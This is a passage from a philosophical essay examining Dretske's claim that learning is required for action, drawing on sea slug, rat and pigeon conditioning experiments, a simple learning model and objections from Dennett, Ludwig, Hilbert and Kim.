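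This exclusion depends heavily on the distinction between an individual and its ancestors. The rat's wiring also came from earlier occurrences of the state, not from today's, and Dretske needs those earlier occurrences to belong to the same animal. That seems reasonable if we are looking for an individual's own reasons, because we don't usually credit people with a reason just because an ancestor had it.

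### Dennett's harmony and the moth's escape

In *Ways of Establishing Harmony* (1991), Dennett asks why learning should count for more than evolution or design. The harmony is between what an internal state means and what it makes a creature do. For example, a state that indicates a predator should cause flight, not approach. An engineer, natural selection or learning could each produce this harmony.

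Dretske gives much the same reply as he did for the plant, and he rules out design for the same reason as he did with the thermostat. Selection connects a state to a movement because of what such states indicated in earlier organisms, whereas learning connects them because of what the state has indicated in this organism. The state's meaning for the individual helps to explain what that individual does only when the connection is learned.

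Selection also produced the rat's ability to learn, so the contrast is less clear than it looks. Millikan (2021) argues in *A Bet With Peacocke* that something entirely new in one organism can still have a function that evolutionary history defines. On this view, a rat's newly acquired state can owe its function to the evolution of the rat's way of learning. If evolutionary history can give a learned state its function, it is hard to see why it could not do the same for an inherited state.

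Dretske accepted much of this. Bauer notes that he endorsed natural functions in his account of representation. So the gilia's seasonal state might well have the function of indicating the season, and misrepresent it in a freak warm spell. But Dretske denied that having such a state is enough for action.

This denial is easier to accept for a plant than for a moth escaping from a bat, a case Dretske discusses in *Explaining Behavior*. Many moths have ears that respond to the ultrasonic cries of hunting bats. A faint cry makes the moth turn and fly away, while a loud one makes it dive or tumble. A moth does not have to learn this. If bats vanished and some harmless insect began to make the same sound, the next moths to hatch would still dive. On Dretske's account, the dive is not an action, because what an individual moth's internal state indicates does not explain why that state makes the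 moth dive.

Dennett's objection has more force here. The moth has sense organs, nerves and muscles, and it is getting away from something. We don't seem to be speaking loosely when we say that it dived because it heard a bat. There is also a practical reason why such responses are inherited, since an animal can learn by trial and error only if it survives its errors, and a moth that fails to dodge a bat dies. If action requires learning, many of an animal's best responses to deadly threats won't be actions.

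Dretske could answer that we are poor judges of these cases. *The emergence of systematicity in minimally cognitive agents* (2013) describes a honeybee bouncing against a pane of glass and a moth circling a light bulb, and observes that we ascribe less agency to an animal when its behavior is obviously automatic or repetitive. A moth doesn't have to learn to circle a bulb or to dive. If only the dive looks to us like the work of an agent, that is probably because it suits the moth's situation better, and our impression tells us little about the origin of either behavior.

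His position also allows that moths can be agents, because it classifies types of output rather than animals. A hawkmoth that visits pale gilias because of an inborn preference would not be acting. If another hawkmoth learned from the nectar it found that pale flowers were worth visiting, its later visits would be actions, even if both moths flew the same route on the same evening.

### A model that learns to block

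Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, defends a learning requirement without relying on beliefs or content. His thesis, which he calls No Agency Without Learning, is that agency requires control and that control must come from learning. To have control, in his sense, an agent must own the mechanism that produces its behavior. He argues that people are not agents at birth and become agents by acting on the world and noticing how it responds.

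Learning in animals is mostly hidden, so Räz examines it in a simple computer model called Projective Simulation, which Hans Briegel and Gemma De las Cuevas introduced in 2012. The model plays the defender in an "invasion game". On each round, an attacker shows an arrow and then moves one step to the left or right. The defender blocks the attack by moving the same way, but it starts with no link between either arrow and either direction.

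The basic model has two inputs (the arrows), two outputs (the moves), and a connection from each input to each output. When an arrow appears, the probability of each move is the weight of its connection to that arrow divided by the total weight of that arrow's connections. Every connection starts with a weight of 1, so the model begins by choosing at random. In the standard rule without forgetting, a successful block adds 1 to the weight of the connection that produced it, and a failure adds nothing. After one successful block in response to the right-hand arrow, the model moves right with probability 2/3 the next time that arrow appears. After ten such blocks, the probability is 11/12.

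Räz compares this model with two others. In one, the designers hard-wire the correct responses, so it blocks every attack from the start. The other moves at random and never learns, so it blocks half of the attacks. He denies that either is a candidate for agency, because the designers determined the first model's behavior and chance determines the second's. The learning model's early moves don't qualify either, since they are random draws using probabilities that the designers set. But its later probabilities come from its own encounters with the attacker, and Räz is willing to call the resulting moves very rudimentary actions.

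He then considers what happens when the arrows reverse their meaning after 250 rounds. The hard-wired model would fail on every round from then on. The learning model can recover, faster or slower depending on how quickly its old weights decay. Versions with faster decay reach a lower peak success rate but adapt sooner.

Recovery can be slow without any forgetting. After 250 rounds, each arrow has appeared about 125 times, and its correct move has a weight of about 120, while the other move has a weight of 1. When an arrow's meaning reverses, the move that now works has a probability of about 1 in 121. On average, the model has to see that arrow about 120 times before it blocks a single attack, and about 760 times before the two moves are equally likely. For most of this period it does hardly better than the hard-wired model, although on Räz's view it owns its mechanism and the hard-wired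 model doesn't. So owning a mechanism in his sense does not guarantee flexible behavior.

Räz's comparison supports a learning requirement for machines better than it does for plants. He excludes the hard-wired model because its designers are in control, but the gilia has no designers. Nobody seems to control the plant, since neither its genes nor selection has a purpose that the plant carries out, so it is unclear why its mechanism shouldn't count as its own. The learning model did not choose its learning rule or the layout of its connections, just as a rat does not choose its inherited way of learning. Räz concedes this about the model and answers that more complex versions can take over some of these choices, which makes agency a matter of degree.

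### Would plants otherwise be agents?

A shorter defense of the learning requirement is that, without it, plants and thermostats would count as agents. Butlin calls this "simple but unsatisfying". The argument is valid. If the other conditions were sufficient for action, the gilia would act, and it doesn't, so they are not sufficient. But the premise that the gilia doesn't act is an intuition, and the conclusion is only that some condition is missing, which could be learning, a nervous system, perception, or the ability to try something else when a response fails.

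Not everyone shares the intuition that a flower can't act. Desmond and Huneman, in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, describe biologists who explain behavior by an organism's agency, its capacity to react to changes in a goal-driven way. They ask whether such agency is real or a useful fiction in bacteria and plants. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, tie agency to hierarchical structure, control and goal-directedness, and say that it is often seen as a property of living systems. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, warns that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. People who are sure that a flower can't act may also be starting from human action.

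Butlin suggests a better reason for requiring learning, which is that an agent should be autonomous, meaning to some degree independent of the information that went into its initial form. This applies to plants as well as machines. Roughly, the gilia's seed already contains the rule that connects the season to the color of the flowers, and the summer only triggers it. A fertilized rat egg contains no rule that connects a lamp to a lever, so to explain the rat's press we have to mention what happened to that rat. This difference is real whether or not the gilia acts, so a biologist who says that it does can accept the difference too. Butlin thinks there is more to say in support of the learning requirement, but grants the requirement to Dretske without a full defense.

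## The sea slug and the overtrained rat: evidence from learning experiments

Dretske's learning requirement depends on his view that, in learning, one indicator among many gains control of one movement. By the late 1980s physiologists could check parts of this view, and Lockery and Stich reviewed their findings to see whether nervous systems learn in the way Dretske's argument requires.

Candidates for C and M were easy to find. Researchers had recorded cells in the visual and touch systems whose activity varies with particular stimuli, and these cells could serve as C. They had also known since the work of the physiologist Charles Sherrington that stimulating the right part of the brain or spinal cord can be enough to produce a blink or a scratch, and such movements could serve as M. The harder question was whether learning connects a C to an M because of what C indicates.

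### A touch and a shock

The clearest evidence came from *Aplysia*, a large sea slug. When something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout, the slug pulls its gill into a cavity on its back. More than 20 sensory neurons, each responding to touch on its own patch of the siphon's skin, connect directly to the motor neurons that withdraw the gill. After a shock to the tail, the slug withdraws its gill much more strongly.

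In 1983 two teams paired the activity of one siphon neuron with tail shocks and left another's unpaired. Afterwards only the paired neuron produced a larger gill response. Physiologists later traced the change to the synapse, the junction between the sensory neuron and the motor neuron. In the model that Lockery and Stich describe, the shock excites a further neuron, which strengthens the connection of whichever sensory neuron was active at the same time.

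This is close to recruitment. Suppose a crab often brushes the front of a slug's siphon and then pinches its tail. The neuron for the front patch is active around the time of the pinch, so its connection strengthens. If the same neuron had served the back patch, its connection would have stayed weak, so what the neuron indicates matters here, as it did for the rat.

The synapse, however, responds to the neuron's activity, whatever produced it. If an experimenter made the neuron fire with an electrode while shocking the tail, the connection would grow although nothing had touched the siphon, and the neuron's indicating a touch would play no part in what the slug learned. Outside the laboratory, a siphon neuron seldom fires unless something touches its patch, so the fact that it indicates touch does determine when it fires together with a pinch. The experiments therefore establish that slugs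 have a mechanism through which indication can matter, but whether it did matter in a particular slug depends on how the neuron's activity arose.

Lockery and Stich also noticed that *Aplysia* doesn't learn the way the thermostat example suggests. The electrician adds a new wire, but in the slug the connections already exist and learning strengthens a weak one. The same seems to be true of less well understood reflexes in many other animals, including vertebrates. Lockery and Stich argued that this doesn't undermine Dretske's account. He needs the animal's history to explain why this indicator, and not some other, controls the movement, and it can do so whether learning strengthens one of several existing connections or grows a new one.

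Their reply preserves the selectivity that Dretske cared about, but the trained slug's response is still partly inherited. An untrained slug already withdraws its gill a little when something touches its siphon, because of how its ancestors evolved, and Dretske did not count inherited responses as actions. After training, the same touch produces a larger withdrawal, and only the increase has the right kind of history. It seems odd to say that thought governs part of a single movement. Like the rat's gradual change over many trials, this suggests that if Dretske is right about action, a movement can be an action to a greater or lesser degree.

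### Rewarding a single neuron

Gill withdrawal is a case of classical (Pavlovian) conditioning, in which an animal comes to respond to a cue because the cue is paired with something important, regardless of what the animal does. Dretske's own example was operant conditioning, in which the food depends on the rat's pressing the lever. Lockery and Stich thought a full account of how operant conditioning works in the nervous system was many decades away.

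Brembs, Baxter and Byrne (2004), in *Extending In Vitro Conditioning in Aplysia to Analyze Operant and Classical Processes*, still described operant conditioning as less understood than classical conditioning, but thought that work on *Aplysia* was narrowing the gap. Two years earlier, they and two colleagues had trained slugs by rewarding their bites. A slug bites by opening its jaws and pushing out a tonguelike organ. It seldom does this when there is nothing to eat, so the team kept the slugs short of food beforehand and put seaweed extract in their water to make them bite more often. They recorded from a nerve in the slug's feeding system and found that it hardly fired during empty bites. When the slug was swallowing food, the nerve fired in bursts of about three seconds, at about 30 impulses a second. They reasoned that stimulating the nerve at this rate might serve as a substitute for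 food.

One group of slugs received this stimulation after every bite. Each slug in a second, "yoked" group received the same sequence of stimulations as a slug in the first, but at times unrelated to its own biting. A third group received none. Training consisted of two five-minute periods.

| Group | Average bites, first period | Average bites, second period |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation after each bite | 11.4 | 15.1 |
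| Same stimulation, unrelated to biting | 11.9 | 10.2 |
| No stimulation | 13.0 | 9.6 |

The slugs in the first group also bit more in tests without stimulation, both right after training and the next day. The yoked slugs had received just as much stimulation, so the increase must have come from the link between biting and its consequence.

The team then examined a neuron called B51, which fires in a sustained burst when the slug makes swallowing movements. In rewarded slugs, it took less electric current to set off this burst. To find out whether the change began in B51 itself, they removed the neuron from untrained slugs, grew it alone in a dish and triggered its burst seven times in ten minutes. B51 became easier to excite when a puff of dopamine, a chemical that carries reward signals in many animals, immediately followed each burst, but not when the puff was delayed by 40 seconds. Lorenzetti,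 Baxter and Byrne (2008), in *Molecular mechanisms underlying a cellular analogue of operant reward learning*, later used this one-cell version of the experiment to study the chemical signals that activity and reward set off inside the neuron.

This result shows how a consequence can restructure the cell that produces a movement, but Dretske also needs an indicator to gain control of the movement, and none did. The researchers designed the procedure so that no cue predicted when a bite would bring the reward, and B51 belongs to the circuit that produces the bite, not to one that detects something in the world. These slugs resemble the rat that gets food for every press, whether or not the lamp is on. They learned to bite more, but what their internal states indicated doesn't explain why. On Dretske's account, the extra bites are therefore not actions, although operant conditioning produced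 them.

However, the bowl may have served as a cue. The researchers argue that without reminders from their surroundings, the slugs would most likely have lost the memory overnight in their home tanks. If so, a state that indicates the bowl might have gained some control over biting, but the experiment did not test for such a state.

*Functional Organization and Adaptability of a Decision-Making Network in Aplysia*, a review of the slug's feeding circuit, reports that pairing a touch on the lips with food makes later touches more likely to start a swallowing movement. The pairing strengthens the connections from the touch pathway to B51 and to the neurons that start the movement. The touch, an indicator of food, does gain control of a movement, but the learning is again classical because the food arrives whatever the slug does.

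### A fear switched off and on

Experiments on rats have taken the synaptic evidence further. In *Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP*, Nabavi, Fox and colleagues (2014) used a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into cells that connect the hearing regions of rats' brains to the amygdala, which rats need to learn fear. The researchers could then activate those inputs alone by shining light through a thin optical fiber, and use the light in place of a tone.

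The rats had already learned to press a lever for a reward, and frightened rats press less, so a drop in pressing measured fear. After flashes of light were paired with foot shocks, the light alone made the rats press less. Flashes and shocks given at separate times had no such effect. The team then measured the strength of the light-driven connections in slices of brain tissue by taking the ratio of the responses of two kinds of receptor. This ratio was 4.4 in rats that had received light and shock together, 2.1 in rats that had received them separately, and 2.4 in untrained rats.

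Next the researchers tried to undo the memory at the synapse. They delivered 900 light pulses at one per second, a pattern that produces long-term depression (LTD), a lasting weakening of connections. A day later the test light no longer frightened the rats. They then delivered five bursts of 100 pulses at 100 per second, which produce long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting strengthening. A day later the test light frightened the rats again. The researchers weakened and strengthened the connections a second time in the same 12 rats, with the same results.

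The experiment separates triggering and structuring causes very neatly. The trigger, ten flashes a second during the test, was the same every day. The strength of a set of connections changed between days, and whether the rat showed fear changed with it.

A strong connection was not enough to produce fear, however. When Nabavi and colleagues applied the strengthening pulses to rats that had never received light and shock together, the light did not frighten them. Nabavi and colleagues suggest that the shock may determine which connections are strengthened, or that it makes further changes elsewhere. Strengthening also failed to restore fear in rats that had lost it through repeated exposure to the cue without a shock.

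This result bears on whose fear it is. The researcher who restores a memory with pulses of light plays a part like the electrician's, but the restored fear owes more to the rat's own learning than the thermostat's wiring owes to the thermostat. The pulses worked only in rats that had been through the pairing, so we cannot explain the fear without mentioning what happened to that rat.

Later work in mice supports this. *Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation* reports that weakening the connections a day after training reduced the animals' fear of a tone for up to 14 days, but not their fear of the place where they had been shocked. Strengthening the connections restored the fear of the tone. *Neural ensembles*, a review, takes the 2014 experiment as proof that synaptic change can cause changes in memory, but adds that learning also changes how easily whole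 neurons fire, as it did in B51.

### Salivating dogs and stubborn pigeons

In Pavlov's best-known experiment, a bell rings, the dog gets meat powder whatever it does, and it soon salivates at the sound of the bell. Lockery and Stich argue that classical and operant conditioning are alike in the respects that matter to Dretske. In each, learning picks out one indicator among many because of what it indicates, and the structuring question has the same kind of answer. They needed this conclusion to use the sea slug's gill as evidence.

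But the likeness is a problem for Dretske's account of action. The dog has a state that correlates with the bell, and it learns to salivate when it is in that state, partly because of the correlation. Salivating therefore meets all three conditions in Butlin's summary of the account. Yet someone whose mouth waters when the oven timer rings hasn't acted, and few people would call the dog's salivating an action either.

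Dretske could have replied, since he identified desire with receptivity to what a movement brings, and the dog's salivating did not bring the meat. So even if the dog believes that the bell is ringing, no desire explains its salivating the way a desire for food explains the press. We could add the condition that the consequences of an output must help to explain why the system learned to produce it.

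The extra condition seems right, but if we accept it, the gill and amygdala experiments no longer illustrate how an action comes about, only how an indicator can gain control of a response. The biting experiments with slugs include the missing consequences but have no cue.

We also have to find out which kind of learning lies behind a given movement, because appearances can mislead. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual stimulus signaled food, and so pecked at it. A casual observer would have thought it was pecking to get food. The experimenters then arranged that a peck would cancel the food. At first the pigeon pecked on every trial and got no food, then gradually stopped pecking. Once it stopped, food followed the stimulus again and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

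Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had suggested that an animal in this position might reasonably believe that its response brings food, because it still gets some. Chicks that approached a food bowl in a similar experiment succeeded about 30 percent of the time. Heyes and Dickinson replied that if the pigeon pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, a run of trials in which it held back and ate should have weakened the belief. Instead, those trials started it pecking again. The best explanation is that it pecked at the stimulus because the stimulus went with food, just as the dog salivates at the bell. Butlin's example of simple agency, a bird that comes to peck selectively at red pellets, could be doing the same, and nobody could tell by watching it feed.

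### Food the rat no longer wants

A more serious objection concerns movements that animals do learn through their consequences. It comes from experiments in which a food loses its value after the animal has learned how to get it.

Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. Later, with no lever present, they made the rats ill after they ate one of the two foods, so that they came to dislike it. They then returned the rats to the lever and gave them no food. Rats pressed less if they had come to dislike the food they had pressed for than if they had come to dislike the other food.

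Because every rat had been ill, illness alone can't explain the difference in pressing. The rats also couldn't learn during the test that pressing now led to something nasty, because no food arrived. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad.

Adams later varied the amount of training. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses before the devaluation pressed less in the test, but rats that had made 500 pressed about as much as if the food had not been devalued. Dickinson called the briefly trained rats' presses actions and the overtrained rats' presses habits. According to him, the same activity can be either, depending on how the animal was trained.

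Dickinson did not think that repetition by itself made the difference. A rat that has settled into pressing fast and steadily no longer experiences what happens when it presses less, so it stops experiencing the relation between how much it presses and how much food it gets. Brief training can have the same effect if pressing and food are only loosely related. Suppose one press in 20 brings food. A rat that presses 10 times a minute gets a pellet every two minutes, and a rat that presses 60 times a minute gets three pellets a minute. Now suppose a pellet becomes available about once a minute and the next press collects it. Both rats get about one pellet a minute, and neither learns much about the value of pressing faster. Dickinson found that this kind of arrangement favored habits even after limited training.

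An experiment with preschool children fits his explanation. The children learned two actions, each of which played a different video clip. During training, some children could choose between the actions, while others had only one available at a time. The experimenters matched how often the two groups performed each action. They then showed one clip until the children were tired of it. Afterwards, the children who had been able to choose preferred the action that played the other clip, while the rest performed both actions equally often.

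### Where Dretske's rat belongs

In 1990 Heyes and Dickinson argued from experiments of this kind that we should not explain an animal's behavior by its beliefs and desires unless we have experimental evidence that the behavior depends on a belief about its result and a desire for that result. They worried that such explanations are too easy to give, since it can seem natural to explain even a sunflower's turning towards the light this way.

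Dretske's rat is unlikely to meet this standard, because its recruited state represents the light, and nothing in the account represents food or the fact that pressing brings food. If the food became poisonous overnight, the connection between that state and the paw would be as strong as before. A rat guided only by this connection would keep pressing, so its pressing is a habit in Dickinson's sense.

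Dretske's conditions also fail to separate the overtrained rats from the briefly trained ones. In both groups, an indicator gained control of the paw because of what it indicated. On the simple learning rule that gave the light's state a weight, further rewarded presses would only strengthen that state's control, so Dretske's account makes the press more clearly an action at the stage where Dickinson thinks it has stopped being one. In another experiment, rats treated with amphetamine for a week before training kept pressing for a devalued food after only three training sessions, while untreated rats pressed less. Both groups had the same training at the lever, so a difference in what their states had indicated during training can't explain why only the untreated rats were sensitive to the food's value.

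Dretske could reply that habits are actions too. People drive home by the usual route or switch on the kitchen light without thinking about what either will achieve, and we still hold them responsible. The philosophical essay *Two kinds of purposive action* might help him. It distinguishes purposive actions that use information without reflection from those done for reasons, and argues that acting with a purpose requires only fitting what one does to that purpose in whatever way one can, as rats, dogs and infants do. On this view an overtrained rat's lever press could count as purposive. But the reply gives up a good deal, because Dretske set out to explain how *reasons* govern behavior, and on this distinction unreflective habits are not done for reasons.

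He might also question whether overtraining produces a separate kind of behavior at all. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained rats while they were hungry and tested them when they were less hungry. The rats pressed the lever as much as before unless they had previously eaten the food pellets when they were not hungry. Rats seem to have to learn from experience that food is worth less on a full stomach. This experience had no reliable effect on overtrained rats in the first two experiments, but when the researchers gave rats more of it in a final experiment, even the overtrained ones pressed less. So some rats that look insensitive to the value of food may not have learned enough about how that value changes with hunger. Heyes and Dickinson accept that researchers are likely to mistake such animals for insensitive ones,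 because a test that fails to change an animal's behavior may have failed to change its desires.

Habits of this kind have proved hard to produce in people in the laboratory. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that volunteers who had trained for several days kept responding for a snack even after eating their fill of it. But in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues described five attempts to create habits by overtraining, all of which failed. The volunteers may have formed habits that did not show, since people can override a habit when they know they are in an experiment and have time to think. Still, the failures suggest that people's ordinary behavior stays sensitive to its results for longer than the rat experiments might lead us to expect.

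This helps the view that people mostly act for reasons, but it doesn't help Dretske explain how they do it. If people remain sensitive to outcomes after long practice, then a learned connection from an indicator to a movement describes them less well than it describes the overtrained rat. (Computer scientists draw a similar line between model-free and model-based learning in machines.)

A better reply would extend the account. The briefly trained rat learned that pressing brings a certain food and that the food makes it ill. In each case an internal state may have gained its role because of what it indicated in that rat's experience, so recruitment could explain how the rat came to have both beliefs. Recruitment less clearly explains what the rat then does with them. When the rat first comes back to the lever and holds off pressing, it has never been rewarded for holding off. It holds off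 because it combines the two beliefs, and a history of rewarded presses can't by itself explain a response that goes against that history.

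## The walk to the refrigerator: whether past learning explains what a person does now

A briefly trained rat that stops pressing for a food it has come to dislike combines two things it learned separately. People do this all day, and Dretske's example was a walk to his refrigerator. In a passage from *Explaining Behavior* that Lockery and Stich quote, he says he went to the kitchen because he was thirsty and "thought there was still a beer left in the fridge." He says that however well biologists came to explain the movements of his limbs, he would remain "the expert on what makes me move the way I do." He wrote that giving up this authority would mean giving up a conception of ourselves as agents.

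The walk is harder for Dretske's account to explain than the rat's press. Suppose a man put the beer in the fridge that afternoon. His belief that it is there is a few hours old, and no reward has ever followed a walk caused by that belief. Lockery and Stich report that Dretske saw only one major difference between such a belief and a rat's, which is that people have many more beliefs, in much richer networks. So on Dretske's account, the network has to make up for the missing history of rewards.

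Critics have often attacked two of Dretske's claims together. His theory of action says that actions are the movements that come from an internal state to which learning gave control because of what the state indicated. His theory of how content causes behavior says that, through this history, the content of a thought makes a causal difference to what a creature does. The two are worth separating because an objection could refute the second and still leave the first as a usable test for action.

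### A belief that nothing has rewarded

The philosopher Andrew Melnyk objected that Dretske's account could not cover novel behavior. In *How Reasons Explain Behaviour*, Dretske (1996) admitted that he had not extended the account that far but maintained that it could be done, and said that chapter 6 of his book was about this problem. He did not offer a finished theory, so we have to ask whether the parts he had already described can explain novel behavior.

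One of those parts is that a belief produces movement only together with a desire. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes Dretske's view that beliefs indicate conditions that will lead to a movement "if the right motivational state is present". A trained rat that sees the lever will not press it unless it is hungry. Because beliefs and desires control movement jointly, the same belief can have different effects alongside different desires, and a combination can be new even if the creature has had the belief and the desire separately before.

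Past learning could explain much more if beliefs have parts. Suppose a man keeps track of 10 things he might want and 20 places where they might be. He can then have 200 beliefs like the belief that the beer is in the fridge. He can't have been rewarded for acting on each of them, but that may not be necessary. Learning could give a role to each of the 10 states that stand for things, to each of the 20 states that stand for places, and to one general routine of going to the place currently linked in his memory to the thing he wants. Those 31 pieces of learning would cover all 200 beliefs, including any he has never had.

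The routine also needs the right kind of history. The learning rule from the rat's four trials here moves a weight a fifth of the way towards each reward. Suppose a child in a house with four rooms sometimes looks for a toy where she remembers leaving it, and sometimes in the nearest room, where she finds it one time in four. If her memory is right nine times in ten, then after ten searches of each kind the weight for following memory will average about 0.80, and the weight for looking nearby about 0.22. If her memories bore no relation to where the toys were, the weight for following them would also average about 0.22. So memory gains control of her walking because it correlates with where things are. She will then follow even a new memory to a place where she has never found anything.

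This is still recruitment, but of a whole kind of internal state rather than one state at a time. Millikan similarly allows that, in evolution, new items can have functions that come from the history of the mechanisms that produce them.

Extending the account from the rat to the man gives the content of a particular state a smaller role. In the rat, a state became connected to the paw's movement partly because that state indicated the light. The man's memory that there is beer in the fridge is new, so its content has not yet helped to connect it to any movement. The general accuracy of his earlier memories of other things shaped him. The theory can therefore explain his walk to the kitchen by the fact that states of this kind have usually matched the world, but not by the fact that this one indicated beer in the fridge.

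The extension also assumes that people learn the routine. If infants inherit a tendency to look for things where they last saw them, the walk depends partly on the kind of inherited link Dretske excluded in the gilia and the moth. He could still point to the learned parts, such as knowing what a fridge is and what beer tastes like, but as with the sea slug's gill, only some causes of the movement would have the learning history his account requires.

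Ludwig doubts that any such extension will work. Suppose I believe you have insulted me. If I am timid, this may not make me do anything. If I am easily angered, I may insult you back, hit you or start planning your downfall, and next week the same belief may lead to something else. Yet if the belief got its content when learning connected it to one movement, its content can't help to explain the others. Ludwig considers a possible fix, which is that learning gives the state a flexible role that depends on what other states are present. He finds this puzzling because the role would have to suit what the belief is about, whereas reinforcement responds only to what reaches the body, such as the taste of food. He doesn't see how it could take account of conditions out in the world.

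The child's search suggests an answer. Reinforcement comes only from finding the toy, but accurate memories lead to toys more often than inaccurate ones do, so reinforcement favors memories that match the house. The rat also learned indirectly, through food in its mouth. Ludwig is right, however, that reinforcing single movements can't produce this flexibility. Some mechanism in the child must already be able to link a toy with a room and use that link to choose which way to walk, and reinforcement only changes how much influence the mechanism has. An account like this for insults would be far more complicated, and Dretske did not supply one. Ludwig's point defeats both theories in their simplest form, in which each belief controls one kind of movement. Both could still be right if learning recruits kinds of states for general roles.

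### Steps that only make sense together

Fetching a beer also takes several steps, and the order matters. Hilbert argues in *Content, intention, and explanation* that even if Dretske's theory adequately explains individual behaviors, it has trouble with extended sequences. In a coherent sequence, each element either helps bring about a goal or makes sense only on the assumption that the goal will come about. Hilbert distinguishes two ways for this to happen, and Dretske's account can handle one of them, chaining.

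In chaining, each step produces the situation that triggers the next. Standing up brings the door into view, going through it brings the fridge into view, and so on. The sequence works because the creature's internal structure fits the structure of its surroundings. Reinforcement can build such a chain if reaching a step counts as a reward equal to that step's current weight. Suppose there are four steps (standing up, walking, opening the fridge and taking the bottle), each with a starting weight of 0, and the drink at the end is a reward of 1. On the first fetch, only taking the bottle gains weight, 0.2. On the second, opening the fridge gains 0.04, because the step after it now has weight. Walking gains 0.008 on the third fetch, and standing up gains 0.0016 on the fourth.

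Chaining connects the first step to the drink only after someone has gone through the whole sequence several times, and even then the connection is very weak. This explanation fits a nightly trip to the fridge but not a plan that someone carries out once.

Suppose the man is expecting a guest on Saturday. On Thursday he remembers the beer in the fridge, realizes he has lent his bottle opener to a neighbor, and goes out to buy another. He also phones the guest to say there is no need to bring drinks. The phone call doesn't help him open the beer, and it makes sense only if he will have beer to offer. He may never have done these things together before, and nothing in the shop triggers the phone call.

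Dretske's best reply is to extend the account again. Over the years the man has acted on many expectations about the results of his actions. When they were accurate, he tended to get what he wanted, and this could have given his expectations control over what he does. Thursday's plan would then come from a way of planning that has the right history, although the plan itself has no such history.

However, the way the parts of this particular plan fit together seems to explain it. He buys an opener because bottles need one and his is next door. These are relations between the contents of his beliefs on Thursday, and no fact about his childhood includes them. A pocket calculator shows how past structuring could still account for this. It gives the right answer to a sum that nobody has typed before because its designers arranged the circuits so that their physical steps follow the rules of arithmetic.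 If learning arranged a person's brain so that its steps mostly follow what his beliefs imply, his history could explain why the parts of his plans fit together, even though it contains none of those plans.

But learning would then have to do for a person what engineers did for the calculator, and it isn't obvious that reinforcing movements would do that. Of all the objections to Dretske's account, this one does the most damage to his theory of action. His conditions were meant to distinguish actions from other behavior, but they apply most easily to habits and chains. Buying the opener is a clear case of action, yet it meets the conditions only if we assume an extension that he did not work out. The objection also leaves a similar gap in his theory of how content causes behavior, but doesn't show that the gap can't be filled.

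### Why he gets up at nine

Suppose a man gets up to fetch a beer at nine o'clock. His learning history was just as complete at eight, when he was sitting still. This supports the common complaint that Dretske explained a general connection but not the movement happening now. Terence Horgan, in a 1991 volume of essays about Dretske's work, and Baker (1991), in *Dretske on the explanatory role of belief*, challenged him on the explanatory role of content. Dretske replied to both.

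Dretske accepted part of the complaint. As late as 2004, he held that biological events trigger behavior and that facts about what internal states represent are structuring causes of it. On this view, the event in the man's brain at nine o'clock gets him out of his chair, and the event's meaning does not help trigger the movement.

A vending machine, a stock example in this debate, makes the position easier to accept. A coin operates the machine through its size and weight, so a worthless disc of the same size and weight would work just as well. But the coin's value is still an important part of explaining the machine's behavior, because it explains why the manufacturer built the machine to respond to objects of that size and weight.

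Reasons do sometimes answer questions about timing. If someone asks him why he got up just then, he might say that he had just remembered the beer, and remembering is an event that happened at nine. What he remembered mattered too, because he would have gone to the garage if he had remembered a beer there. Dretske's account is consistent with all of this. A memory of a beer in the garage would have been a different state, and the same learned routine would have taken him there instead. But the account can't give the memory any effect at nine that is due to its meaning rather than its physical properties.

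The complaint therefore defeats the theory of how content causes behavior if that theory requires content to have an effect on every occasion. It does not defeat Dretske's weaker claim that the relation from which content derives helped to set up the behavior. It also does not defeat the theory of action, because that theory classifies a movement by the route that produced it and by how that route came about, and neither depends on the content having its own effect at nine.

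One proposed repair would give content a causal role in each particular case. Dretske held that raising an arm is more than the arm's rising, since it includes the internal cause. The repair extends this non-reductive view of behavior to mental states. If a belief is likewise more than a brain event, its content might be part of the cause. But the internal cause of the arm's rising is active when the arm goes up, while the extra element in a belief, on Dretske's account, is mostly a learning history. Including that history in the belief doesn't make the history active when the person walks to the refrigerator.

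Paul Noordhof suggested instead that content supervenes in part on the intrinsic properties of the person who has the thought. (One thing supervenes on another if the first can't differ without some difference in the second.) Content that depended partly on what the man's brain is like now would be better able to affect what he does now. In his 1996 reply, Dretske acknowledged one of the defects Noordhof had found in his account, saying he had known about it when he wrote the book, but denied that Noordhof's theory was better. One reason to side with Dretske is that, although whatever part of the content depended only on the man's brain might help to move his legs, the soprano problem would return for the rest if the rest is what makes the belief about beer and not about something that looks and tastes like beer.

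Ludwig has a simpler worry. If Dretske is right, asking why somebody did something means asking about a learning history, which Ludwig finds implausible. He imagines being convinced that someone has existed for only five minutes. We would still explain what this person does by citing his reasons, and we would be even surer of doing so if we were that person. Whether a creature without a past could have reasons at all is best discussed with Swampman, the philosophers' example of a man who comes into being by accident. But the worry about what we are asking also arises in ordinary cases. It is stronger because Dretske set out to preserve a person's authority about why he does things, and hardly anyone remembers how he learned to look for drinks in refrigerators.

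Dretske can separate knowing a reason from knowing what makes it a reason. People recognize a ten-dollar bill without knowing which press printed it, even though a bill from the wrong press would be a forgery. Similarly, the man can know that he wants a beer and thinks there is one in the fridge without knowing how those states came to have their contents. This preserves his authority about what he believes and wants, but it doesn't give him authority about the further claim that these states control his legs because of what they indicated in the past. If the explanation of his walk includes that claim, he has less authority about it than Dretske hoped.

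### What physiology leaves for reasons to do

Jaegwon Kim's essay *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior* (2010), which first appeared in the 1991 volume, presents Dretske's problem as a case of a larger one. Kim says that anyone who believes minds are real has to explain how mental events can cause anything. His challenge to Dretske rests on a principle he defended in other work, that one event can't have two complete and independent explanations unless it was caused twice over.

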